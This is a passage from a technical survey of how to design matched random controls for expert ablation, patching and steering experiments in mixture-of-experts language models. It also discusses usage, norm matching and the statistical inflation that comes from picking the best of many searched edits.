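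Routers that use the softmax values directly as gate weights, such as those of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, need extra care because shutting out even an idle expert changes the output. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing experts before the softmax multiplies every surviving gate weight by 1/(1 − P), where P is the total probability of the removed experts. With such a router, the toy layer from earlier would return 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 10 = 4. Removing C, which never runs and has a probability of 0.15, would raise that to 4/0.85 = 4.7. When between a quarter and three quarters of the experts were removed from these two models, the rescaling lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 8.5 points compared with leaving the surviving weights alone. On these models, a researcher should keep the original gate weights or choose an alternative that matches the target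 in total probability as well as usage.

### A random effect of exactly zero

Ternovtsii and Bilak, in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, used a control that had almost no exposure. Their models have at most 84 million parameters and eight layers, but each layer has 1,024 tiny experts. One version selects 12 experts per token in a single round, and the other selects 4 in each of three rounds. Each expert writes in only one direction, so the researchers could work out which words it promotes. They picked one expert for each of four categories (time words, places, numbers and discourse connectives such as "Moreover") and blocked it on relevant prompts. The table shows the change in the probability of the category's words and the KL divergence, which measures how much the whole next-word distribution changed.

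| Expert blocked | Change in probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Time words | −33.7% | 0.139 |
| Places | −23.2% | 0.512 |
| Numbers | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Discourse connectives | −0.4% | 0.000 |
| One random expert, in each category | 0.0% | 0.000 |

The router makes 12 selections among 1,024 experts for each token, so a uniformly drawn expert is active on at most 1.2% of tokens. Even if blocking any active expert cut the probability by 33.7%, the average cut over many random draws would be 0.4%. With ten draws, there is an 89% chance that none of the drawn experts was active on a given token. The zero effects measured for random experts therefore reflect how rarely the router selects them and don't show what those experts do when they run.

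Two of the four carefully chosen targets also had almost no effect. Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that the router rarely selected these experts on the test prompts. This is sensible, but low usage would explain the zero effects of the randomly chosen experts equally well. The result also doesn't show whether the expert for numbers matters on the tokens where it runs.

Other results in the same paper are more informative. When the researchers also blocked the 99 experts closest to the time expert in routing space, the probability of time words fell by 33.4%, almost the same as before. The router selects the experts nearest to a token's position, so some of these neighbours were probably active or next to be selected on the same tokens, and blocking them could have changed the result. A random set of 100 would also have been a real test, since it would contain at least one of a token's 12 active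 experts about 71% of the time.

In a separate experiment, Ternovtsii and Bilak zeroed whichever active expert had the most weight in a layer. The KL divergence averaged 0.232 in the first layer and 0.162 in the seventh, both higher than the 0.139 for blocking the time expert. Zeroing an expert doesn't bring in a replacement, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that random alternatives drawn from the active experts would have changed the output considerably. A matched control should test whether those alternatives would have lowered the probability of time words in particular.

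### Equal numbers but unequal usage

The random sets in *Routes of Reasoning* had more exposure than that, but probably still less than the targets. To find their targets, Wang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.5, label each sentence or clause of 330 solutions from each of six datasets as planning, deriving a result, restating, recalling a fact, reflecting or concluding. They ranked the experts in each layer by risk difference, tried different sets on development problems separate from the test problems, and fixed which experts to use, and how many, before the final test. For the mathematics competition AIME 2026, for instance, the development set was 15 problems from two other competitions.

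The chosen sets shortened the output by a median of 30.4%, while random sets of equal size lengthened it in 14 of 16 settings. But the ranking favours experts that the router selects often. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ten experts in a layer most strongly associated with planning, reflection or conclusion receive 15 to 23% of that layer's routing. Ten random experts out of 128 would receive about 8% on average, so the associated sets are used roughly two to three times as often.

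Those percentages describe sets of ten experts within a layer, not the larger sets that Wang and colleagues edited, but they give a rough idea of the possible mismatch. This model makes 384 expert selections per token, 8 in each of 48 layers. Shutting out 200 random experts would remove 12.5 of these selections on average. If the 200 planning experts have the same surplus as the sets of ten, shutting them out would remove between 24 and 37. The planning edit would then disturb the model much more than the random one, even though both involve 200 experts.

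The difference in usage matters for the size of the effect but much less for its direction. Higher usage alone would only make a random set lengthen the output further. For a random set to shorten the output, its effect per use would have to change sign as the disturbance grew, for example because a badly damaged model gives up early. The planning edits never lowered accuracy by more than half a point, which is evidence against this. More damage also made the output longer in a single problem that Wang and colleagues followed in detail. The unedited model used 1,494 tokens. Shutting out 30 experts for deriving results raised this to 1,758, and shutting out 100 made the model run to its limit of 16,384 without reaching an answer.

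Another of their experiments avoids the mismatch by keeping the same experts and changing only where the edit applies. They split 100 solutions by Qwen3.6 at the point where the model first states an answer, and shut out the planning experts on only one side of the split. Shutting them out before that point hardly mattered, since the model reached its answer after 422 tokens instead of 441. Doing so only after it shortened the output as much as editing the whole solution did.

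In the three models for which the study gives figures, the first answer comes 8 to 21% of the way through, and 12 to 18% of the planning sentences come before it. Planning is therefore about as common before the answer as after it, so the planning experts were probably used at a similar rate per token in both parts, and a difference in usage is unlikely to explain the result. More probably, the same experts have a different effect per use once the model has an answer. The study lacks a random set of experts used as often as the planning experts, which would show how much of the 30% depends on choosing those experts.

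### Does a heavily used expert do more each time it runs?

If frequently selected experts also had larger effects per use, matching for usage would control for both factors. Engmann, Adriano and Giese tested usage as one of four statistics in *From Observation to Intervention*, the audit described earlier. They compared only experts active on the same token, so exposure is equal by design. They report the difference in loss between removing the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked expert as Cohen's d, which is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

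Across all 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, d stayed below 0.23, and its sign often changed from one layer to the next. For usage, the 15 values ranged from −0.13 to 0.16. A result counted as reliable only if it passed a t-test at p < 0.0025, a threshold adjusted for the number of tests, and a rank-based Wilcoxon test agreed. No combination met both conditions.

If effect per use has nothing to do with usage, matching is necessary because the average effect of shutting out an expert grows in proportion to its usage. Shutting out an expert that runs ten times as often then does ten times the damage on average, even if the expert is not special in any way.

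The audit can only rule out fairly large differences in effect per use. With 200 positions, d must exceed about 0.22 to pass the t-test, and the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.14 to either side. The evidence that the method was sensitive enough is the one ranking that Engmann and his co-authors counted as reliable, by routing weight on the specific token at OLMoE's last layer (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013). But the Wilcoxon test for that result gave p = 0.019, which misses the corrected threshold of 0.01 for this part of the study. They had rejected a very similar result in Qwen1.5-MoE (d = 0.222) because its Wilcoxon p-value of 0.036 was too high. The OLMoE result would also have failed if they had required it to pass both tests, so it is weaker evidence of sensitivity than they suggest.

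Depth makes a much clearer difference than any of these statistics. In the progressive removal experiment, which the previous section cited for its extremes, they removed the active experts of OLMoE one after another, starting with the highest routing weight, at 500 positions per layer. The table shows the average increase in loss, in nats:

| Experts removed, of 8 active | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
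|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

At layer 7, removing seven experts did only about twice the damage of removing one, so almost any choice of experts looks harmless there. Engmann and his co-authors argue that this redundancy, rather than good selection, explains why pruning by routing statistics works. The random alternative should therefore match the target in layer as well as usage.

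The damage also varies widely between positions, which the averages don't show. At the last layer, removing seven experts raised the loss by less than 0.02 nats at half of the positions, but by more than 2.6 nats at the worst 5%. Two experts with the same usage can therefore have very different average effects if only one runs at those sensitive positions.

### Equal usage but unequal damage

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop MoE*, show how much damage can vary when usage is equal. They trained eight small models that send each token through the same block of layers several times, with 64 experts in the block. To find out whether rarely used experts are dispensable, they counted selections on one sample of text and collected the least-used experts until these made up about 10% of all selections. They then drew 20 random groups from the remaining experts, each with about the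 same total share of selections. Finally, they shut out each group in turn and measured the loss on a separate sample. The table gives the increase in nats for four of their 16 comparisons:

| Model (layers × experts), training text | Least-used group | Random groups, mean | Random groups, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (8 × 8), 20 billion tokens | 0.141 | 0.087 | 0.044–0.143 |
| Foil-1 (1 × 64), 20 billion tokens | 0.298 | 0.287 | 0.099–0.779 |
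| Base (8 × 8), 100 billion tokens | 0.134 | 0.113 | 0.061–0.177 |
| Foil-2 (2 × 32), 100 billion tokens | 0.136 | 0.236 | 0.096–2.035 |

In the last row, the most damaging random group raised the loss 21 times as much as the least damaging one, although both had the same share of selections. Matching usage equalises exposure, but a single matched group could still make almost any target look strong or weak. A study needs many matched groups, and 20 is a reasonable number for seeing the spread.

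In each of the 16 comparisons, shutting out at least one random group did no more damage than shutting out the least-used group. In three models trained on 20 billion tokens, shutting out the least-used group did more damage than shutting out at least 19 of the 20 random groups. Rarely used experts are clearly not dispensable in these models. It is harder to tell whether they contribute more per use, because the groups contain different numbers of experts. The least-used groups contain 9 to 12 experts, while about six experts of average usage would make up 10% of the selections. Shutting out more experts may do more damage even when the total usage is the same.

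In larger models too, how often an expert is used doesn't reliably indicate how important it is. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that keeping only the most frequently active 75% of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite lowered performance on mathematics by more than 10%. Ali and colleagues trace the failure of frequency-based pruning in the same model to a single "super expert". Conversely, when *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* shut out up to 32 of the experts that Command A+ uses most widely across different kinds of text, accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by only about 11 points, with no sudden collapse.

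### Is usage part of what makes an expert responsible?

If a researcher claims only that the model depends on certain experts for Arabic, the total effect is the right quantity, and random sets of equal size are a reasonable comparison even if they are used less often. When the router sends Arabic text to the target experts, they process more of it than other experts do, and a control matched for usage would correct for this and understate their role.

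The stronger claim, that the experts compute something about Arabic that others do not, requires a comparison with random experts used equally often, because the researcher has to show that each use of the Arabic experts matters more than a use of other experts. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* selected its families by how strongly routing favoured them on one kind of text, so the Arabic family probably ran more often than the random sets on Arabic and less often on English. This difference in usage may explain some of the contrast between the family's large effect on Arabic and its small effect on English. Reporting both the total effect and the effect per use lets readers judge either claim.

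### How to match for usage

Usage depends on the text, so a researcher should measure it by running the unedited model on the evaluation prompts, including any system prompt. If the model generates text, the measurement should include that text too. The measurement does not use the outcome of any edit, so it does not give the target an unfair advantage.

Usage counts from other text can be far off. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compared how often models select each expert in English and in other languages or subjects. In nearly every case, most experts differed only slightly, while a few ran much more often in the other language or subject. A search for specialised experts picks out those few, so counting on English text would understate how often the target is used but barely change the counts for the controls.

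Even a different instruction can change the routing. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) adapted models with different kinds of prompts and compared the routing of identical tokens. They measured the change in a layer as half the sum of the absolute differences between the experts' old and new shares of selections, which is the fraction of routing that would have to move to restore the old pattern. A researcher who must rely on usage counts from other prompts can use the same formula to check how well those counts fit the evaluation prompts.

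Once usage has been counted, the simplest procedure is nearest-neighbour matching. For each expert in the target, the researcher lists the others in the same layer whose usage is within, say, a tenth of that expert's, and draws one at random. If the target expert runs on 18% of tokens, experts between 16.2% and 19.8% qualify. Matching each expert separately keeps the number of experts the same, their layers the same and their usage similar, which matching only the group's total usage does not. For large sets, it is quicker to sort each layer's experts into bins by usage and draw replacements from the same bin. The top bin needs checking, because usage can vary widely within it.

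Heavily used targets may have no match. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* found activation rates above 10% for several experts on a set of mathematics problems, followed by a long tail below 2%. There are a few ways to deal with this:

- Apply the edit to the target on only some tokens. If the target runs on 30% of tokens and the closest alternative on 12%, shutting out the target with a probability of 0.4 at each token gives both the same expected exposure. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) uses a random gate of this kind to control how many positions receive a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the hidden state. The drawback is that the comparison then tests a weaker edit than the one in the claim.
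- Combine several less-used experts from the same layer until their total usage equals the target's. This gives up the match in number.
- Edit only the tokens on which the target runs, and compare it with another expert active on the same tokens. Exposure is then exactly equal, and this is usually the best choice for a single expert.

If none of these is practical, the target's total effect can still be reported, but not as evidence that the expert is special.

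When researchers choose a target by risk difference, any expert that matched its selection rate on both kinds of text would have the same score, and would normally be part of the target too. A control can match a planning expert's overall usage, but it will still run less often on planning sentences and more often on the rest. Losses belong to particular tokens, so researchers can correct for this by calculating the effect per use separately for each kind of sentence. They cannot do this for output length, which belongs to the whole run.

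Which tokens an edit reaches may matter as much as how many. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) isolates the effect of token choice for steering vectors by comparing methods that use the same direction, layer, strength and number of edited tokens, and differ only in where the edit applies. Expert studies could do something similar by shutting out the same experts at different points, as Wang and colleagues did before and after the first answer.

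Finally, the researcher should check that the edit changed the selection. The zero-selection check in *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* catches a mask that does not work, but an expert that never ran would also pass. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* counted selections before and after masking. They fell from thousands to zero, which confirms that the experts were in use and that the mask removed them. Engmann and his co-authors added two more checks. Removing an expert had to change the loss more at a position where the expert was active than at one where it was not, and the loss had to return to its original value once they undid the edit.

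The most useful number to report for a random baseline is the share of tokens on which the selected experts changed, for the target and for every control. That number would have let readers of Ternovtsii and Bilak's test see immediately whether the random expert had ever been active.

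## Does the advantage survive matching for magnitude?

Two experts can run on the same token and still push the hidden state by very different amounts. A larger push can change the behaviour more even if it points in a less useful direction. For a small change δ to a layer's output, the effect on some score S is approximately

$$\text{effect} \approx \nabla S \cdot \delta = \|\nabla S\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$$

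Here ∇S is the gradient, which points where the score rises fastest, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, and θ is the angle between the gradient and the change. Suppose the gradient has length 1. A target whose change has length 4 and cosine 0.10 raises the score by 0.40, while a random alternative with length 2 and cosine 0.15 raises it by 0.30. If the target's change is shortened to length 2, it raises the score by only 0.20. The target's original advantage therefore came from the length of its change, even though the alternative had the better direction.

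### Three measures of size

An expert's gate weight is the share that the router gives it. The norm of its contribution is that weight times the length of the expert's output. The norm of the resulting change is the distance between the layer's output before and after the edit. In the toy layer from earlier, the three measures disagree about A and B:

| Expert | Gate weight | Norm of contribution | Change when shut out |
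|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 1.25 | 6.7 |
| B | 0.375 | 3.75 | 0 |

A has more gate weight than B, but B contributes three times as much to the output. Shutting out A still changes the output far more than shutting out B, because B gains weight and C, which has a large output, replaces A. If the researcher removes a contribution but keeps the route fixed, the second and third measures are equal.

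Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* that an expert with a high gate weight may return a short vector, so gate weight alone can be a poor measure of how much an expert contributes. They scored the experts of DeepSeek-R1 by gate weight times output norm and removed half of the 256 in each layer. The model then averaged 66.6 on eight benchmarks, compared with 56.5 when they ranked experts by gate weight alone and 67.2 with every expert in place. Their score also emphasises the tokens on which the experts change the hidden state most, so output norm may account for only part of the gain.

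In Qwen1.5-MoE, *From Observation to Intervention* found rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.74 between an expert's gate weight and the norm of the change from removing it, so matching gate weights should remove some of the difference in size, but not all. A larger change also doesn't always do more damage. In both this model and OLMoE, the average change from removing one expert was about 40 times as large at the last layer as at the first, but gate weight predicted the damage only at OLMoE's last layer, and only weakly. Norms are easiest to compare within one layer. To compare across layers, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divides the length of a steering vector by the average length of the hidden state at the layer where the vector is added.

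### Restoring one expert's contribution

The study of factual recall by Lu and colleagues controls for both gate weight and norm. Its score, as before, is the lead of the true next word over a false one:

$$\Delta = \ell(\text{true}) - \ell(\text{false})$$

where ℓ is the model's raw score for a word. They kept facts for which both words are single tokens, the true word leads by at least 1.0, and noise on the subject cuts that lead by at least 0.5. Both the 128 facts for choosing the expert (discovery) and the 128 for testing it (validation) passed this filter.

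They added the noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. It had three times the standard deviation of the embedding matrix, and in Qwen3 it cut the lead by 5.7 on average. They then replaced one expert layer's output at the last token with its output from the undamaged run, and measured the rescue:

$$\text{Rescue} = \Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{noised}}$$

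Layer 44 was identified using the discovery facts. On the validation facts, restoring that layer gave a rescue of 0.901, compared with 0.592 for the next-best layer.

A layer's output is a sum, so they could also restore one expert's part of it. With $c_e$ for the expert's contribution under the route the token actually took, the patch is

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noised})$$

which they added to the layer's output in the noised run. Such a patch can be long because the expert's contribution changed a lot between the runs, or because the expert ran in only one of them.

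They considered only experts that were active in the undamaged run on at least 64 of the 128 discovery facts, and picked the one with the highest mean rescue. Without this threshold, an expert that ran on only two facts could have ranked first by chance. In Qwen3 they picked expert 69. When they varied the threshold from 32 to 96 and repeated the split with five random seeds, expert 69 ranked first in all 25 combinations. However, an average expert in this model runs on about 6% of tokens, so the threshold would exclude an expert that matters greatly for a small family of facts.

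### Matching the gate weight, then the norm

Their basic measure of specificity compares the chosen expert e* with a set R of other experts active on the same prompt in the same layer, three of them in Qwen3:

$$\text{Spec} = \text{Rescue}(e^*) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\text{Rescue}(r)$$

This is the 0.400 from earlier. For a stricter comparison, they replaced the random experts with the active expert whose gate weight w in the undamaged run was closest to the target's:

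$$r^* = \arg\min_{r}\;\bigl|w_r - w_{e^*}\bigr|, \qquad \text{Spec}_{\text{gate}} = \text{Rescue}(e^*) - \text{Rescue}(r^*)$$

They then shortened the longer of the two patches until both had the same norm:

$$\tilde\delta_e = \delta_e\,\frac{\min(\|\delta_{e^*}\|,\,\|\delta_{r^*}\|)}{\|\delta_e\|} \qquad \text{for } e = e^* \text{ and } e = r^*$$

The table gives the mean rescue on the 116 validation facts for which expert 69 was active:

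| Patch restored | Original norms | Equal norms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 69 | 0.513 | 0.239 |
| Expert with the closest gate weight | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| Specificity | 0.459 | 0.188 |

The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 0.322 to 0.607 with the original norms and from 0.119 to 0.259 with equal ones.

Gate weight seems to explain none of the advantage. Expert 69 beat the average of all the other active experts by 0.441 and, on nearly the same facts, beat the one with the closest gate weight by 0.459. With only seven candidates, even the closest gate weight may be quite different, so a study that uses this control should report the remaining difference in weight.

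Norm explains more of the advantage. Specificity fell by 59%, almost entirely because the rescue from expert 69 fell by more than half. Its patches must usually have had the larger norms. If rescue grows in proportion to norm, their norms were about twice as large.

The 59% figure depends on the norm chosen for both patches, so it does not show that 59% of the effect was spurious. If the researchers had scaled up the smaller patch instead, the same assumption of proportionality suggests that the gate-matched expert would have restored about 0.11, leaving a lead of about 0.40. The ratio depends less on this choice. With the original patches, expert 69 restored 9.5 times as much as its match, and at equal norms it restored 4.7 times as much. The difference in norm therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two in its advantage, and direction for nearly a factor of five.

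### The same expert with another fact's patch

Shuffling the patches controls for size without any rescaling. When Lu and colleagues gave each fact a patch that expert 69 had produced for another fact, the rescue fell from 0.463 to −0.032. Both conditions use the same vectors and so have the same distribution of norms, which means size cannot explain the difference.

The kind of fact could still explain the difference. Specificity was 1.35 for people's places of work, 1.16 for administrative regions and 0.91 for countries, but zero for genres and −0.17 for playing positions in sport. Each figure is based on only five to seven facts, but the pattern would fit an expert that helps with places in general. Swapping patches between two facts of the same kind would test this.

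The effect is also partial. Expert 69 accounts for 51.4% of the layer's mean rescue but restores only about 8% of the lead that the noise removed. Most of the 0.463 comes from a higher score for the true word (0.394), and the rest from a lower score for the false one. The true word became more probable for 67% of the facts, but it did not become the model's top answer for any of them.

### When only the pair stands out

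Gate matching is impossible in Mixtral because its router selects only two experts per token, which leaves just one other active expert to compare with the target. If the target's gate weight is 0.7, the other expert's is always 0.3. Scaling still works because it changes the patches without changing which experts are chosen.

The recurrence rule picked expert 6 in layer 19. On the 83 validation facts where this expert was active, it restored 0.081 less than its partner with the original patches and 0.062 less at equal norms (0.046 against 0.108), so the partner's larger patches don't fully explain the gap. The specificity of −0.175 given earlier covers all 128 facts, and about 70% of that deficit comes from the 45 facts for which the router had not selected expert 6 in the undamaged run. That part reflects how often the expert runs, which is the problem usage matching addresses. In a larger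 sample with looser filters, the confidence interval ran from −0.270 to 0.014. There is good evidence that this expert has no advantage over its partner, but weaker evidence that it is worse.

Restoring both selected experts gave 0.461, practically the same as restoring the whole layer. This is mostly because the two experts supply the layer's entire output in the undamaged run. The leads of 0.303 and 0.176 over the average of other pairs are more informative, but a particular alternative pair could have done as well.

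The pair comparisons match the number of experts but not their gate weight or the norm of their patch. An expert idle in both runs has a patch of zero, so random pairs from all eight experts will often make a smaller change. The selected pair has therefore not passed the test that expert 69 passed in Qwen3. That test would be easy to add by summing the two patches in each pair, discarding pairs whose sum is zero, and scaling the remaining sums to the same norm. Scaling each expert's patch separately would not match the pairs, because two patches of norm 1 can have a sum with any norm from 0 to 2. The random sets of 16 in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* have the same limitation. The router favoured each of that paper's families on one kind of text, so the family probably also contributed more than the random sets on that text.

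A set of experts needs its own test because its effect can differ from the sum of its members' effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the effect of a set equals the sum of its members' separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. In their GPT-2 small example, ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the score difference by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads of a known circuit. Some heads in that circuit act as backups and have little effect until others fail. A set of experts could likewise beat its matched alternatives even if none of its members does so alone.

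### Equal length is not equal disturbance

Later layers respond strongly to some directions and barely at all to others, so two pushes of the same length can disturb a model very differently. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, express this for a unit direction v that a researcher adds with strength c:

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^{\top} F\, v$$

Here κ is the KL divergence between the original and edited next-word distributions on neutral prompts, and F (the Fisher information) describes how sensitive the distribution is to each direction. Matching norms fixes c, but the rest of the formula still varies by direction. The paper therefore adjusts c separately for each direction until κ is about 0.1. A study of experts could scale its patches the same way, by adding them to unrelated prompts and measuring κ.

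In one test, a learned direction that makes Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with a user who is wrong, moved the score by 4.23. None of 320 random directions with the same κ reached that, and 95% of them stayed below 2.35. This is a weak test, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to the learned one. Another 320 directions came from the original pairs of examples, after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of these beat the learned direction, but all four pointed largely the same way as it did, with cosines above 0.80, so they are weak evidence that an unrelated direction could do as well.

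For the same reason, a random vector is a weaker control for an expert's patch than another active expert's patch of equal norm, which the model produced at that point. *RouteVerify* (2026), which edits mixture-of-experts models while they check the steps of a solution, uses a random direction scaled to the length of the real replacement as a control. It warns that beating this control does not rule out a structured replacement unrelated to correctness.

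Advantages often survive matching for magnitude. In Raj's tests of seven behaviours in four models, steering vectors substantially outperformed both controls matched for norm and controls matched for KL divergence.

### Could scaling push the model out of its normal range?

Halving an expert's patch may produce an output that the expert never produces by itself. This may put the layer in a state that no ordinary prompt produces, and later layers may respond to it in unusual ways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching can create such states even without scaling. Suppose a network's normal states fill a circle. Combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the top point gives a state about 1.4 radii from the centre, well outside the circle. Lu and colleagues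 mix states in a similar way when they add one expert's clean contribution to an otherwise damaged layer.

Researchers have good reason to scale the larger patch down to the smaller norm, even though the resulting difference looks less impressive, because shortening a patch moves the state back towards the noised run, whereas lengthening one moves it further away. They could also apply both patches at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the common norm. If the target keeps its advantage at every size, an odd response to one particular size is unlikely to explain it.

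Comparing the edited state with natural ones also helps, but it can miss the problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edits kept the length of the hidden state between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original, inside the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such measures by planting hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. On a pronoun task, distance from the nearest natural state identified those interventions less accurately than chance in every model. It worked far better to limit later neurons to the values they take in natural runs and measure how much of the decision disappeared, unless every neuron in the pathway stayed within its own range.

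In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, one optimised method relied on such neurons for about 30% of its successes on a grammar task. Patches copied from the model's own runs are not optimised in this way, so the risk is probably smaller for expert 69, though the downstream check would be worth running.

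### Matching away a real effect

Another objection is that norm matching controls for too much. The choice of expert determines the patch, and the patch has its effect partly through its norm. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls this over-control, because holding a variable fixed blocks the part of a cause's effect that passes through it. If expert 69 matters partly because it writes a strong signal when the model has learned a fact, equal-norm scaling removes some of what the researchers want to measure.

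Scaling does avoid the worse mistake of comparing only facts for which the two patches happen to have equal norms. *A First Course in Causal Inference (2023)* explains that comparing cases with the same value of a variable that the treatment affects generally has no causal interpretation, because the cases may differ in other ways. For instance, the facts for which expert 69 writes a short patch may be those the model recalls poorly. With scaling, the researcher sets the norm for every fact instead of selecting facts by their norms.

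The relevant number is 0.459 for the claim that restoring this expert brings back more of the answer than restoring a similarly weighted one, and 0.188 for the claim that the expert's contribution points more towards the answer. A study should report both. Matching on gate weight is less of a problem, since the router sets it before the expert produces any output. But a researcher who claims that the router relies on an expert for certain facts should not match on gate weight either.

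### Restoring a clean state is not correcting an error

Restoring a contribution shows that it helps while the rest of the model remains damaged, but not how much the undamaged model would lose without it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both measures, and on one task in GPT-2 medium the two rankings correlated at only 0.15. The interaction behind this disagreement tends to grow with the distance between the clean and damaged states, which is large when the noise is three times the normal spread of the embeddings.

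The study also used only facts that the model already knew. The researchers caused each error, then used the undamaged run to correct it. When a model makes a mistake by itself, there is no clean run of the same prompt to copy from. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tried the closest substitute, correct solutions to problems the model only sometimes solves. Copying hidden states from a correct solution into a wrong one, or blending the two, destroyed accuracy. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) also found that copying in a correct state does not repair sign errors in mathematics.

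Neither result rules out correcting errors through experts, because a whole hidden state carries much more than one expert's contribution, and two solutions to the same problem may not line up word for word. The cross-lingual study described earlier is more relevant because it edited experts and started from natural errors. However, forcing in the experts it had found did not help the model answer in the languages where it had failed.

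## How should the comparison be tested when the target was found by searching?

Matched controls account for differences in number, usage and size, but not for how many edits were tried before one was chosen. If a researcher tries 200 edits and compares the best one with a single random edit, the search has had 200 chances to produce a good result and the random baseline has had only one.

### The best of many equal draws

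Suppose N edits all have the same true effect, and their measured effects scatter around it in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the best measured effect exceeds the true one by

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. For different numbers of draws, this gives:

| Number of draws | 1 | 5 | 10 | 32 | 200 | 1,000 |
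|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the best, in units of σ | 0 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.07 | 2.75 | 3.24 |

If σ is 5 points, the best of 32 useless edits looks about 10 points better than no edit on the data used to choose it, but on new data its average advantage is zero.

The same thing can happen without any measurement error. Running a model twice along the same route gives practically the same probabilities, but chance partly determined which word came next in the text. Suppose a solution could continue equally well with "so" or "thus", and the default route gives each word 50%. Some other routes give "so" 60% and "thus" 40%, and the rest do the reverse. Whichever word the text contains, a search will find a route that gives it 10 percentage points more than the default does. Averaged over both continuations, every route scores 50%, so none is better than the default.

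### Rank and gap on the hardest tokens

This matters for the 20-point gap that Yoon and colleagues found between a model's default route and the best of 33 routes. They took one correct solution to each of 100 difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. At each token, they added random noise to the router's scores for its 32 highest-scoring experts and kept the top eight, repeating this 32 times. The alternative routes therefore take as much compute as the default and are plausible by the router's scores.

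They sorted the tokens by the average probability that the alternative routes gave to the actual next token, calling them confident above 90%, ambiguous above 50% and up to 90%, and fragile at 50% or below. The average excluded the default route, so chance variation in the default's own probability did not affect the sorting. The table gives percentages for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the rates that would result if all 33 routes were interchangeable.

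| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile | If interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7 | 14.3 | 6.9 | – |
| Default ranks first | 51.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Default in the top five | 68.8 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 15.2 |
| Default in the top ten | 80.5 | 26.5 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Probability under the default | 99.6 | 77.9 | 40.2 | – |
| Probability under the best route | 99.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | – |

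A rank treats all 33 routes alike, so the search does not inflate it. On fragile tokens, the default ranks first about a quarter as often as chance would predict, but ranks in the top ten more often than predicted. A route that is rarely extreme would produce this pattern. In a simple normal model where the default is a third of a standard deviation better than the average alternative but varies only half as much from token to token, it would rank first on about 0.4% of tokens, in the top five on 10% and in the top ten on 36%. The default could therefore be slightly better than a typical alternative even though it rarely ranks first.

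Yoon and colleagues also found that the default's probability closely follows the alternatives' average. This result is more useful because it doesn't depend on selecting the best alternative. On fragile tokens, the router's top choice does about as well as a random choice among its highest-scoring options, which supports their conclusion that the router's scores carry little information there.

The gap is harder to interpret. It can never be negative, because the default is one of the 33 routes, and it grows with the spread between routes even if the default is as good as any. If the 33 probabilities were normally distributed around a common mean, a standard deviation of 9.8 points would be enough to produce a gap of 20.4. The results for fragile tokens in other models show that a large gap does not require a poor default:

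| Model, last layer | First | Top five | Top ten | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If interchangeable | 3.0 | 15.2 | 30.3 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.8 | 10.5 | 36.7 | 20.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8 | 23.7 | 44.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.6 | 5.1 | 26.2 | 24.9 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.4 | 27.8 | 59.0 | 20.8 |

In OLMoE, the default ranks first twice as often as expected by chance and reaches the top ten on 59% of tokens, yet OLMoE's gap is as large as Qwen3's. DeepSeek-V2-Lite falls below chance at all three cut-offs, but a default that varied little could also produce that result. The share of tokens on which the default beats the median alternative would be more informative than any of these columns.

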